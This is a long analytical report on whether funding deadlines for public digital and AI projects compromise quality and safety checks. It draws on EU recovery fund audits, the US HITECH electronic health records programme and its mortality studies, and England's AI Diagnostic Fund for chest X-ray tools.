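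Darau also reported that the government had moved 63 applications to the cloud, instead of the planned 30, and had automated 240 administrative processes. These counts don't show whether civil servants use the automated processes or whether the government handles people's requests faster.

The national offices were not well placed to notice if a finished system later fell out of use. In 2023 about half of those surveyed said that their monitoring systems gave no early warning of delays or did not flag the reversal of a completed step. Without such a flag, an office could miss that a hospital had launched an AI tool in August and abandoned it by December.

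### What the auditors found about results

The European Court of Auditors (2025) examined the fund's digital projects and found that some governments had not put the money towards their main digital needs. The fund's indicators also matched those of the EU's digital strategy poorly, which made it hard to measure what the fund had contributed. *EU Court of Auditors*, an article on the news site heise online, reported that much of the money had been wasted, which is a stronger claim than the auditors' own summary supports.

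The European Court of Auditors' next audit of this kind, *Use of RRF support in public administration* (2026), looked at the €49.1 billion, or 8.5% of the fund, meant for improving government itself. According to Apelblat (2026), in *EU financial watchdog clashes with Commission on funding to public administration*, the auditors selected 235 reforms and investments, studied 15 countries that the EU had advised to improve their public administration, and visited Czechia, Germany, Greece and Spain. They then assessed how far each government had followed the advice.

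No government had fully followed any recommendation. The auditors judged that governments had acted on just over a third of the recommendations to a large extent and on more than half only marginally. Governments tended to prefer measures they could carry out quickly, such as investment in digital systems, and left many deeper problems alone. This bias is expected under the deadline view. But the fund's rules also required every government to spend at least a fifth of its money on digital measures, so the deadline does not explain all of the preference for software. The auditors had no similar fund without a deadline for comparison.

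The audit's figures on results are worse. Only 36% of the measures examined had achieved significant results so far, and the auditors found limited results or no evidence of any for the rest. 43% had proper indicators of results, which would show, for example, whether a procedure had become faster or cheaper.

### Missing proof and proof of failure

Of every 100 measures, 64 had no significant results to show and 57 had no proper indicator. If both figures cover the same measures, between 7% and 43% of measures had a proper indicator and still showed no significant results. The minimum is 7% because at most 57 of the 64 can have lacked an indicator. The maximum would require every successful measure to have lacked one, which is unlikely because results are easier to find where somebody tracks them, so the true share is probably towards the lower end. The auditors had much less evidence on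 the rest of the 64, so the figures do not show that 64% of the measures failed.

The audit also came out in October 2026, less than two months after the deadline for completing the work. A new personnel system or licensing portal can easily take a year to change anything, so some of the measures without results may be too new to have any.

A separate audit of the fund's reforms for businesses had similar findings. Most of those reforms were running late, and only a small share of the completed ones had brought tangible results, according to Poland Insight's *EU recovery funds still falling short in supporting European businesses*. This is slightly stronger evidence of disappointing results, because the auditors were judging reforms that governments had already completed, though a legal reform may still take years to affect companies.

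Governments could have provided some of the missing evidence at little cost. Each one publishes a list of the 100 largest recipients of its money, but public bodies account for more than 80% of the amounts on those lists. When a ministry hires a software company, the list names the ministry as the recipient, and in the auditors' sample only Bulgaria published what its contractors received. Researchers therefore can't use the public data to compare hurried software contracts with unhurried ones.

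The Commission has answered some of these points. On public administration, a spokesperson told Apelblat that the EU's recommendations are few and reflect a choice of priorities, and that they "are not the only national priorities or challenges". This is a fair answer to the finding that governments had not followed the recommendations, since a useful digital service may have nothing to do with the EU's advice. But 57% of measures lacked a proper indicator, and for those neither the auditors nor the Commission can say much about whether the service was useful. The Commission also claims that it may not ask what projects actually cost, but the auditors find the regulation unclear on this.

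The Commission also estimates that each euro of the fund's €140 billion in digital spending can generate €1.50 of economic output in the EU by 2030. This is a forecast of the overall effect, so it can't show whether individual systems that governments delivered in a hurry work well.

### Italy's courts

Italy offers the best evidence that milestone funding can work. The Commission found that Italy had completed all 376 milestones and targets in its €194.4 billion plan, the fund's largest, according to The Brussels Times' *Italy completes €194b post-pandemic recovery plan, achieving all EU targets* (2026). Its achievements include results as well as outputs. Civil and commercial cases now take half as long as in 2019, and criminal cases take over 30% less time. Public bodies pay their suppliers in under 24 days on average, and health authorities in under 34.

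A government can't produce such figures by signing a contract or switching on a computer. Italy also had staffing problems, yet it completed its plan even though 156 of its steps, about two-fifths, fell in the last payment request. Its record is also evidence that an understaffed administration can meet a fixed deadline.

Italy did have room to adjust. The auditors found that it had asked to change all ten of its investments in their 2024 sample, and that the Commission had agreed each time. The court figures also lack a comparison, so courts might have sped up somewhat anyway, for instance if fewer people brought cases. Shorter cases also do not necessarily produce better judgments.

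A result target for a hospital's AI tool would need the same care. If the funder paid for faster X-ray reports, radiologists could meet the target by checking the AI's suggestions less closely. A target for missed cancers would be harder to meet that way, but measuring it would take hundreds of confirmed cases and a long follow-up, and a fund that closes on a fixed date may not leave enough time.

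## Does fast stimulus spending cause harm? US hospital records after 2009

In 2009 the US government began a programme that paid hospitals and doctors to replace paper files with electronic health records by set dates. Enough time has passed to judge its effects, and researchers have counted deaths, errors and breakdowns. The EU recovery fund, by contrast, closed before anyone could tell what most of its systems had changed. Although the software was not AI, the US programme is the closest large precedent for using public funding with deadlines to bring software into a safety-critical service.

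### Fast money and its auditors

The programme was part of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the stimulus law that Congress passed in February 2009 to fight the recession. Budget officials first put its cost at $787 billion and later at about $830 billion. President Barack Obama wanted agencies to spend 70% of the money by 30 September 2010, which gave them about 19 months, according to GAO's *Grant Implementation Experiences Offer Lessons for Accountability and Transparency* (2014). Agencies also had to commit most of the money by that date.

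Fraud was a risk, so Congress created a Recovery Board made up of inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The board's analysts checked recipients against records of criminal convictions, tax debts and bankruptcies, both before and after the money went out. In one case, they found that a company's officers also ran more than 15 other companies, many at the same address, which had together collected millions. Recipients had to report every quarter on how they had used the money, and the board published the reports online.

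Other auditors began checking programmes before they finished. Every two months, GAO reviewed spending in 16 states and Washington, DC. The Denver city auditor sent officials short alerts during an audit, and the city fixed the problems after the second alert. The Department of Energy used stage gates, reviews that a project must pass before moving to its next phase, for its large projects and kept them after the stimulus ended.

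Reported fraud was low. *Fighting fraud, waste, and abuse* (Fine) quotes the board's chair, Earl Devaney, as saying that fraud usually takes 5% to 7% of large government outlays but took less than 1% of stimulus spending. The White House (2010) put active fraud investigations at less than 0.2% of reported awards. Neither source is neutral, since Glenn Fine sat on the board and the White House was reporting on its own program. Both figures also miss undetected fraud, and the White House published its figure before much of the grant money had gone out.

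Agencies also finished much of the work as planned. GAO reported that 72 of the 78 nuclear clean-up projects completed by April 2012 had done their planned work and run no more than 10% over their cost targets. Another 34 projects were still running, and projects that run late often have more problems.

The speed also caused problems elsewhere. The Department of Energy estimated that it needed about two years to write national standards for certifying home insulation workers, so the insulation work went ahead without them. GAO's *National Overview* (2010) raised concerns about whether that programme was meeting its requirements. Congress gave federal inspectors general extra money for oversight but gave state auditors none, and the Massachusetts auditor had to put staff on unpaid leave for six days. DOI OIG's *Lessons Learned from the Recovery Act* (2013), a review covering 16 agencies, reports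 that officials had too little time to plan or develop performance measures and couldn't have kept up the effort for long. Government Executive's *Historic Effort to Track Stimulus Spending Wraps Up* (2015) reported that the board tracking the spending closed in September 2015. Nobody took over its analysis centre, which would have cost about $10 million a year.

The stimulus is fairly good evidence that a government can spend fast without losing much to fraud if it pays for extra auditors. It is weaker evidence about quality, because fraud checks catch dishonest recipients, and hospitals that install a system badly are usually honest.

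### Paid to use it

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, or HITECH, was the part of the stimulus that dealt with medical records. Payments began in 2011. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* puts the total at $21.8 billion for hospitals and $16.2 billion for office-based providers. It reports that 98% of hospitals and 60% of eligible office-based providers took part.

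To be paid, a hospital or doctor had to show "meaningful use" of a certified system. *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care* describes the programme's three stages as adopting records, exchanging data and using the records to improve patients' outcomes. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* that the requirements included recording certain patient data, reporting on quality and using software that supports doctors' decisions. Latecomers received less, and from 2015 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, also cut its payments to hospitals and doctors that had not qualified. According to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, hospitals had until 2016 to declare that they met the second stage.

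Meaningful use was a form of milestone funding that required staff to use the system, beyond signing a contract or meeting a launch date. Its stages were meant to move from outputs towards results. But the requirements dealt mainly with processes, such as collecting data, adopting secure email and counting the messages, and some critics called it a "check the box" programme. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* adds that these processes had little to do with how clinicians worked. In 2013, 59% of hospitals had some kind of electronic record, but only about 6% met every requirement of the second stage.

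Recipients mostly certified for themselves that they had met the rules. In 2017 the US health department's inspector general checked a sample of 100 doctors and found 14 who had not. From this he estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid doctors $729 million of the $6.1 billion it had given them by mid-2014. That is 12%, far above Devaney's 1%, though an improper payment can result from poor paperwork as well as from a false claim.

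### Two years sooner

The share of hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015. To estimate how much of this HITECH caused, a study compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals (Health Data Management, *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*). Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 points a year afterwards (University of Michigan, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*, 2017). Adoption among ineligible hospitals sped up from 0.1 to 3.3 points a year. The study subtracted that speed-up and credited HITECH with about 8 points a year (AJMC, *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals*). Over the five years from 2011 to 2015, this comes to about 40 points of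 the 74-point rise.

The ineligible hospitals are an imperfect comparison because they had hardly been adopting electronic records before 2011. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) found a smaller effect among independent hospitals. By 2011, 77% of these had electronic records, against an estimated 67% without the payments, and they would have reached 77% by 2013 without them. Each extra adoption cost about $48 million, because the government also paid hospitals that would have adopted records anyway. The two studies define adoption differently, and Dranove and colleagues start from 48% in 2008. Their data end in 2011, the year the payments began, so they don't cover the effects of the later deadlines and penalties.

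If Dranove and colleagues are right, the subsidies and deadlines mostly led hospitals to adopt electronic records two years sooner. Whether that was worth the money depends on what happened to patients when hospitals switched.

### Deaths before and after

The best-known warning about installing hospital software quickly is older than HITECH. The Children's Hospital in Pittsburgh took six days to install a computer system for ordering drugs, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation* (Han, Carcillo and Venkataraman, 2005) compared deaths among children brought in for specialist care in the 13 months before installation and the five months after. The share who died rose from 2.8% to 6.57%, without adjustment for how ill they were. One explanation the researchers gave was that giving drugs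 through the system took longer.

Another children's hospital prepared for such problems. Its staff wrote standard sets of orders to save doctors time, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in emergencies, and stressed that doctors and nurses should keep talking face to face. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, found no change in deaths in its intensive care unit over the next 13 months. A comparison of two hospitals can't prove that the preparation made the difference, and neither hospital was trying to meet a deadline for a HITECH payment. But this preparation takes staff time before launch, and a tight deadline leaves less of it.

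Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) looked for similar harm in 2011 and 2012, when HITECH payments had begun. They studied 17 hospitals where they could verify the launch date of a new records system, and compared Medicare patients admitted in the 90 days before and after the launch with patients at 399 other hospitals in the same areas. Deaths within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% to 7.15% at the 17 hospitals, but after allowing for changes at the other hospitals, the researchers found no significant difference in deaths, readmissions or safety events. The study is too small to rule out a modest harm. A real rise of 0.4 percentage points would have meant more than 100 extra deaths among the 26,453 admissions after the launches.

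The most quoted finding comes from *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018), which followed 3,249 hospitals from 2008 to 2013 and counted the functions in each hospital's record system. The study measured deaths within 30 days among patients aged 65 and over with any of 15 common conditions, according to UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018). Mortality was 0.11 percentage points higher for each function a hospital had at the start. It then fell by 0.09 points a year for each of those functions, and by 0.21 points a year for each function the hospital added during the study.

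MDLinx's *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates* reports that the average hospital started with 5.7 electronic health record functions and 13.46 deaths per 100 admissions. Multiplying the effects per function by 5.7 gives 0.63 extra deaths per 100 admissions at the start, falling by 0.51 a year, so the extra deaths would disappear after about 15 months.

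The researchers interpret this as early trouble that faded while hospitals learned to use their systems. That is plausible, but the higher mortality was associated with functions that hospitals already had in 2008, before Congress passed HITECH, and some of those systems were probably years old. Hospitals that computerised early may also have treated sicker patients. The functions that hospitals added during the HITECH years, the ones a deadline could have rushed, were associated with lower mortality, with no reported early increase. So the study is weaker evidence of harm from hurried launches than people who cite it tend to assume.

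Small and non-teaching hospitals gained the most, which is unexpected under the capacity view. The researchers suggest that for these hospitals, installing a new record system was a large, visible project that prompted other improvements in care. If so, the software itself accounts for only part of the gains.

Most other studies find a small benefit or none. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) covered 708 hospitals between 2000 and 2007, before they had federal deadlines to meet, and found slightly lower 30-day mortality after adoption. *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care* found no gain in outcomes between 2008 and 2011. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) pooled 42 studies from several countries and found 6% lower odds of death with electronic records.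 If 10 patients in 100 would otherwise die, about 9.5 would die with electronic records. Many of the studies compare the same hospital before and after adoption, so some of the measured benefit may come from unrelated improvements in care. Only two of the 54 studies in the full review, the Pittsburgh study and a trial of an automatic alert for kidney injury, found more deaths.

Adopting electronic records during the subsidised rush doesn't seem to have been dangerous on average, but no study here compares hospitals that hurried to get a payment with hospitals that took their time.

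### Errors and certificates

Death rates across thousands of hospitals can hide a bad few months in one of them. Reports of drug-safety problems in children rose fivefold when one large academic health system changed its records software, then returned to their old level after three months, according to *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*. Part of the rise may have come from staff watching more closely. Breakdowns remained common even after hospitals had finished launching their systems. In a survey by the health department's inspector general, 59% of hospitals reported an unplanned outage in 2014, and the outages delayed care at about a quarter of those hospitals, Healthcare Dive reported.

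The government checked the software itself mainly through certification, in which approved testers reviewed each supplier's product before hospitals installed it. The rules also required tests in real use, but Co and colleagues write that the programme's checks after installation were never effective.

At least one supplier was accused of cheating on the certification test. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sold record systems to doctors, agreed to pay $155 million to settle a US Justice Department case. The department alleged that the company had programmed in only the drug codes the testers would ask for, although the software was supposed to find any code in a full database. Suppliers had a strong motive to cheat, because doctors could not claim payments for using uncertified software.

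Even honest certification did not cover what hospitals did with the product afterwards. Co and colleagues studied Medi-Span, a database that triggers warnings when a doctor orders a dangerous drug. They ran a standard test on the product with every alert switched on and compared its score with the scores of hospitals that used it in 2018. The table shows the percentage of unsafe orders that set off a warning.

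| Type of unsafe order | Product as supplied | Average hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 94% | 65.7% |
| Could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% |
| Wrong for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong for the patient's illness | 100% | 36.1% |
| Dangerous with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |

Individual hospitals scored between 24.2% and 100% overall. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the differences, so the researchers concluded that each hospital's own settings mattered far more. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Medi-Span, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Hospitals can have good reasons to switch alerts off, since doctors stop reading them when there are too many, but it is hard to think of a good reason to miss nearly a fifth of potentially fatal orders.

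These tests took place seven or more years after the payments began, so a rush to launch can't fully explain the results. The average score rose from 61.1% in 2017 to 68.8% in 2019, which suggests that hospitals were still improving their settings long after they had earned the payments.

### Weighing haste against delay

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year of the kind that Lin and colleagues studied, and that the study's figures reflect cause and effect. The system would cause about four extra deaths before the early harm ended. By the end of the third year, it would be preventing about nine deaths a year. If that benefit lasted, launching a year late would lead to nine more deaths and prevent at most four, however well the hospital used the time. A delay of up to five months would save lives overall if it prevented all the early deaths. The pooled estimate from Bogale and colleagues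 would put the yearly benefit at about seven lives, which hardly changes the conclusion.

A launch that goes badly wrong changes this calculation. If deaths in the same hospital rose by as much as they did in Pittsburgh, for the same five months, about 16 more patients would die, nearly as many as the records would save in two years. If the records don't reduce deaths at all, as some of the studies suggest, waiting causes no extra deaths and the hospital might as well prepare properly.

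So the case for HITECH's dates is reasonable for the average hospital but poor for the few that were heading for a disaster. Testing each installed system shortly before launch might have identified those few, which a single national date could not do. The Medi-Span study used such a test, in which doctors enter orders for made-up patients and get a score at once. The test has existed since 2009, and the government could have made a minimum score a condition of payment.

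### From records to AI

The gap between a certified product and an installed one probably exists for AI too, and may well be wider. A local manager can check a drug warning against a rule that anyone can look up, such as a maximum dose, but has no such rule for checking an AI tool that reads X-rays.

Other lessons from the death rates don't apply well to AI. Record systems store and display information, so staff often notice when one fails, because a screen is slow or a test result is missing. They can work around the fault, and they get faster with practice. An AI tool that misses a tumour produces a normal-looking report. Radiologists may learn when to distrust the tool, but they may also come to trust it too much. The 15 months that record systems appear to have taken to catch up therefore can't be used to predict how long AI tools will take. Suppliers can also update an AI model after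 launch, so a hospital that tested it carefully in March may be using a different version by June. Record systems get updates too, but these rarely change which shadows on a scan count as suspicious.

AI tools that draft letters or summarise notes are more like records, since a doctor can compare the draft with the facts. Kidney alerts are more like AI tools that give advice, and one of the two studies that found more deaths tested an alert. But one trial isn't enough to show whether giving advice is riskier than storing records.

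HITECH paired its deadlines with practical help. From 2010 the government funded regional centres that helped small and rural practices choose suppliers, train staff and protect patients' data, as *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes. By 2014, 89% of the practices that took part had adopted electronic records. Practices that sign up for help are probably keener to adopt records than the rest, so the centres' work can't explain all of that adoption. Similar centres would suit rural clinics that have nobody to test an AI tool.

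The argument for subsidies with a deadline is weaker for AI than it was for electronic records. In 2008 fewer than one hospital in ten had electronic records on the strict definition, whereas 81% of US hospitals already used some form of AI in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Generative AI also spread faster than electronic records did under HITECH's subsidies from 2011 to 2014. If a fund pays for something that hospitals are already buying, much of its money will go to those that would have bought it anyway, as it did among Dranove's independent hospitals. Small rural hospitals are a partial exception, since those with the federal "critical access" status were about 8 percentage points less likely to use AI that predicts patients' risks. *Aligning incentives* cites meaningful use as a precedent for paying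 doctors to adopt AI, but would make payment depend on evidence that the tools improve efficiency or patients' health.

Hospitals also skip checks when no grant is about to expire. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* found that, in a 2024 survey, hospitals that had evaluated their predictive AI less thoroughly were more likely to be early adopters of generative AI. Its explanation is that adoption depended more on a hospital's records supplier and budget than on its ability to test and monitor the tools. A later deadline would do little for such hospitals unless they were also required to test the tools.

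## What happens to checks when AI money has a timetable? England's AI Diagnostic Fund

Researchers have followed England's AI Diagnostic Fund more closely than any other AI programme with a timetable, from the offer of money to the software's first use on patients. The fund is far smaller than the American subsidies for medical records, but its evaluators observed some of the checks directly, in the meetings where hospital staff approved the software.

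### A plan for one winter

The UK government announced the fund on 23 June 2023 and wanted the tools to speed up diagnosis "this winter", according to its *£21 million to roll out artificial intelligence across the NHS*. It had some reason for optimism, because 86% of England's stroke networks already used AI to help with diagnosis. The money went to imaging networks, regional groups of NHS trusts (the bodies that run England's public hospitals) that plan scanning together. Of the 124 trusts with acute hospitals, 66 took part.

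NHS England expected the networks to run their tenders in October 2023, sign contracts in November and start using the tools in December. That left one month to connect the tools to each hospital's computers, get them approved and train staff.

The evidence on chest tools was thin for a plan that moved so fast. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to buy, had listed the open questions, including whether the tools saved time, whether they harmed patients and whether they worked equally well for different groups. NHS England arranged for researchers to study these questions once hospitals were using the tools, so any bad results could only come after the contracts were signed.

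### What the evaluators could see

Ramsay and colleagues collected their data between March and September 2024. They held 51 interviews with network leads, radiologists, IT staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and training sessions, and read 166 documents, including tender scores and safety assessments. They studied ten networks and, in three of them, looked closely at two trusts per network. The observations are the most valuable part, because a completed safety form doesn't show whether anyone did the checks properly.

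The evaluation probably makes the programme look somewhat better than it was. Two networks did not take part because they felt they lacked the capacity, and one of them was in serious difficulty with its AI project. The researchers interviewed people closely involved in the work, who may have liked it more than their colleagues did, and interviewed no patients. Most of the tools were not yet in use, so this phase of the evaluation could not measure their accuracy or how radiologists used them on a busy day.

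### A year late

Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the timetable in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*. The table compares the plan with what happened in the three networks they studied closely. The last three rows are calculated from the dates they report.

| | Plan | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
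| Contract signed | November 2023 | March 2024 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| Tool in use | From December 2023 | September to December 2024 | July to December 2024 | January 2025 |
| Contract to use | 1 month | 6 to 9 months | 2 to 7 months | 4 months |
| Contract late by | | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Use late by | | 9 to 12 months | 7 to 12 months | 13 months |

Of the 66 trusts in the programme, 24 were using a tool by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. About a third were still not using one 18 months after the planned start.

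Much of the delay had nothing to do with testing. In the third network, ten of the 13 months passed before anyone signed a contract. That network then took four months from contract to launch, while the first took at least six. The networks met every week and shared documents, so the third may have reused paperwork from those further ahead. It may also have started preparing before it signed, or hurried. The dates fit all three explanations.

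December 2023 was a target rather than a strict spending deadline. Ramsay and colleagues mention no trust that lost its funding because it launched late. The fund is therefore good evidence of what hospitals do when a funder lets the date slip, but only indirect evidence about enforced deadlines.

### What took the time

The networks first had to choose suppliers, and competition was strong. Each network received between four and nine bids, whereas a fifth of the money in competitive American federal tenders went to contracts with a single bidder. Only two of the 16 suppliers that bid won contracts, and losing bidders then contacted every network. Some asked for feedback, others suggested bias, and a few brought legal challenges. Several network leads had never dealt with this before. The networks also could not sign contracts for their trusts, so some named one trust to handle the contract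 and others left each trust to sign its own, which added several more weeks.

After the contract was signed, each tool had to receive images from the hospital's archive and send its results back to the radiologists' screens. Trusts in the same network often used different archives, so technicians had to repeat the work at each one. One network had already moved its trusts to a shared system, so it did much of this work only once. Another used the programme to make the same move, which delayed its AI tool but should make the next one easier to install.

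Approvals were repetitive too. Each trust had its own safety and data-protection forms, and many would not accept a form that another trust had already filled in. Evans, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) report the same complaint from a workshop of NHS buyers, suppliers and clinicians in *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation*. Buyers alter the national forms to match their own level of caution, but don't share the changes because they fear looking out of step with other hospitals. Filling in nine versions of the same form delays a launch without making it safer.

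In one trust, the clinical safety officer sped up approval by joining an extended project meeting to go through the list of hazards. Few hospitals had staff to spare for this. "A key problem was that clinical staff were already very busy," Ramsay said in Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025). Trusts without a project manager gave the job to clinicians or IT staff on top of their normal work, and in some places their inexperience delayed the launch.

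### Working back from a fixed date

The three networks' dates are enough for a rough schedule. Suppose a network's money runs out on 31 March 2029, and by then its hospitals must be using the tool and have three months of results to show.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Use on patients, up to the first results | 3 months | 1 January 2029 |
| Trial running, in which the tool reads scans but nobody acts on it | 2 months | 1 November 2028 |
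| IT connection, tests on old scans, approvals and training | 5 months | 1 June 2028 |
| Tender, scoring, disputes and contract | 8 months | 1 October 2027 |
| Choosing the use, writing the specification and collecting figures on the old service | 3 months | 1 July 2027 |

The eight months for the tender are close to the average for the three networks, which signed contracts five, seven and 11 months after October 2023, when tenders were planned. The seven months from contract to launch match the time taken by the slower hospitals in the second network. The two stages total 15 months, close to the 14, 14 and 15 months the three networks took from October 2023 to their last launch. NHS England asked for its first results three months after launch. The three months at the start, and the split between preparation and trial running, are guesses.

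The whole schedule takes 21 months, but it puts the launch in the first week of January, when hospitals are busiest. Moving the launch to the start of October would mean starting the schedule on 1 April 2027, 24 months before the money runs out, so a two-year grant would leave no slack.

With a one-year grant, planning and the tender would take 11 months, leaving one month for everything between contract and launch. NHS England's plan also allowed one month for this. The deadline on an expiring budget would be easier to meet, since the network would only have to sign a contract by the closing date, but it would then be committed to a tool it hadn't tried.

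Even the 21-month figure covers only the networks that finished. In June 2025, 20 months after the planned tenders, 23 trusts still had no tool in use. A funder who sets one fixed deadline for every hospital is therefore asking the slowest third to work faster than the slowest third did in England. More staff could speed up the paperwork. The Nuffield Trust's *Mixed-method evaluation of implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2024) gives funders the choice of allowing enough time or paying for enough people to go faster.

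### Which checks held

One interpretation is that hospitals kept to the checks and let the timetable slip. They could have met the December target only by skipping approvals, and the evaluators describe no hospital that did so. Another is that some of the checks became formalities. The table shows what Ramsay and colleagues found for each check.

| Check | What hospitals did | Where it was weak |
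|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Panels scored rival bids, usually with most weight on quality | Some members doubted that they could tell the bids apart |
| Fairness to different patients | A required consideration in every tender | It rarely changed the choice, and some called it "box-ticking" |
| Testing | Staff ran old scans through the tool, and some trusts had a trial period | The stated aim was mostly to see whether the software worked with local systems |
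| Safety and data protection | Each trust ran its own approval process | Staff repeated the same work in different formats |
| Training | Suppliers trained a few clinicians, who trained the rest | Some staff still lacked confidence afterwards |
| Monitoring | Networks had to supply figures on the old service before NHS England released funds | Eight of 11 networks had done so when the evaluators looked, with gaps |

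The chosen suppliers ranked between first and third on quality in every network, but as low as seventh on price, so panels weren't simply taking the cheapest offer. However, panels largely scored what suppliers had written about themselves. Some decided on documents alone, and members complained that there was so much technical material they might have missed something important. Bids often described a computer set-up that the hospitals didn't have, which a demonstration on the hospital's own system would have quickly revealed.

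The weakness in testing matters more because a tool can receive every image, return every result on time and still miss cancers in the local population. Ramsay and colleagues describe tests of whether the data flowed properly, but they don't report that any trust measured its tool's error rate on its own patients before launch. Few trusts could have done so convincingly, because such a test needs many confirmed cancers.

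Both readings are probably right, but about different checks. The launch date slipped when a named person had to sign first, as with patient safety or data protection. Work that needed no such signature was more likely to be superficial. Telling patients that software has analysed their scan fits the same pattern, since hospitals have no formal duty to do it and two of the ten networks had no plans to.

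The timetable doesn't explain all of this. Three more months would not have taught panel members to judge an algorithm, and fairness often carries little weight in public tenders. But the interviewees said the tight timetable made it hard to involve colleagues and to understand how the tool would fit their service. Comparing the networks that prepared quickly with those that took longer might separate the effect of the timetable from that of the lack of expertise, but nobody has done this.

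Late launches are not evidence that the tools harmed anyone. They also aren't strong evidence that hospitals were careful, since legal paperwork can delay a launch just as software testing can.

### The human who reads first

The most important safeguard was the rule that staff read each scan before looking at the AI's result. If the two disagreed, the human reading took precedence. This gave patients some protection even at a hospital that had chosen a poor tool or done too little testing.

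The rule depends on people following it when they have 60 scans left and half an hour to go, and the first phase of the evaluation ended too early to show whether they did. Training mattered a good deal, but one trust couldn't restrict the tool to trained staff because its imaging system didn't give each person separate access. It kept a written log instead, and its staff recognised that a log would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where many more people come and go.

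The rule also does not cover the software's sorting of scans. In eight of the ten networks, the tool moved suspicious scans to the front of the queue before anyone had read them. If it wrongly rates a cancer as normal, a radiologist still reads that scan, but the patient may wait longer because other scans have moved ahead. At least one network reorganised its reporting to stop scans that looked normal from waiting longer.

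### What happened to patients

The second phase of the evaluation covered hospitals that were already using the tools, so it left out trusts that had struggled to launch them. Its plan, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, allowed for up to 12 trusts. It would study three of them in depth, chosen partly because their data were likely to be good.

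The Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports that, where this could be measured, the tools had prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer, leaving about 10% in the ordinary queue. Scans that suggested cancer were also more likely than less urgent ones to be reported within 24 hours, though this should be true in any hospital.

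The other results were inconsistent. After introducing the tool, some trusts sent more people for follow-up and others sent fewer, and the evaluators couldn't say why. Hospitals had made other changes at the same time, such as adopting standard reporting codes, and in some places the backlog was already shrinking before they introduced the AI. Trusts with enough capacity for CT scans, the usual next step after a suspicious X-ray, did better.

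The tools seemed to save money, and health outcomes improved slightly. The gain in quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year, was negligible. The cost figures have gaps because hospitals had to reconstruct them afterwards. Staff mostly liked the tools and found it reassuring to have a second check.

Hospitals were poorly equipped to notice faults. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, said in an interview with the Nuffield Trust that his biggest surprise was how badly prepared many trusts were to measure the tools' effects. The programme apparently did not consider this when it decided where the money went. NHS England did make payment conditional on figures about the old service, a simple stage gate, but a hospital could supply those figures and still be unable to track errors after launch. One trust had to stop using its tool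 because the supplier went bankrupt. Better software testing would not have prevented that, but a check on the supplier's finances might have.

None of this shows that the tools harmed patients. The evaluators have published no count of cancers that staff missed because of a tool, and with monitoring this weak, a small rise in such cases could easily go unnoticed.

The best evidence on whether using AI to reorder the scan queue helps patients comes from LungIMPACT, a trial that was not part of the fund's evaluation. It ran at five English trusts from July 2023 to December 2024 and covered 93,326 chest X-rays ordered by family doctors, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports that radiologists wrote their reports sooner when AI moved abnormal scans forward,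 but patients with cancer were not diagnosed significantly sooner. Cancer stage and time to treatment were also similar in both groups.

Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told Clinical Services Journal that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting" (*AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*). Patients still had to get their results, get a CT appointment and wait for a clinic, and none of those steps had become faster. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that hospitals should not use AI to sort the queue for X-rays of this kind.

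If sorting the queue brings no diagnoses forward, patients lost little from the fund's delays. However, the trial tested only sorting, and only for patients sent by family doctors. It didn't measure the benefit of a second opinion on each scan, or how much sorting helps in emergency care.

The trial does give an idea of how much work a second opinion creates. The AI and the radiologist's report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. Experts reviewed these cases and found something that needed action in 23.9% of them. Either the software or the radiologist might have spotted the problem, so this figure doesn't show which was right more often. An average English acute trust takes nearly 5,000 chest X-rays a month, so at the trial's rate its staff would have almost 1,500 disagreements to resolve. A hospital that hasn't planned for this work will do it in a hurry.

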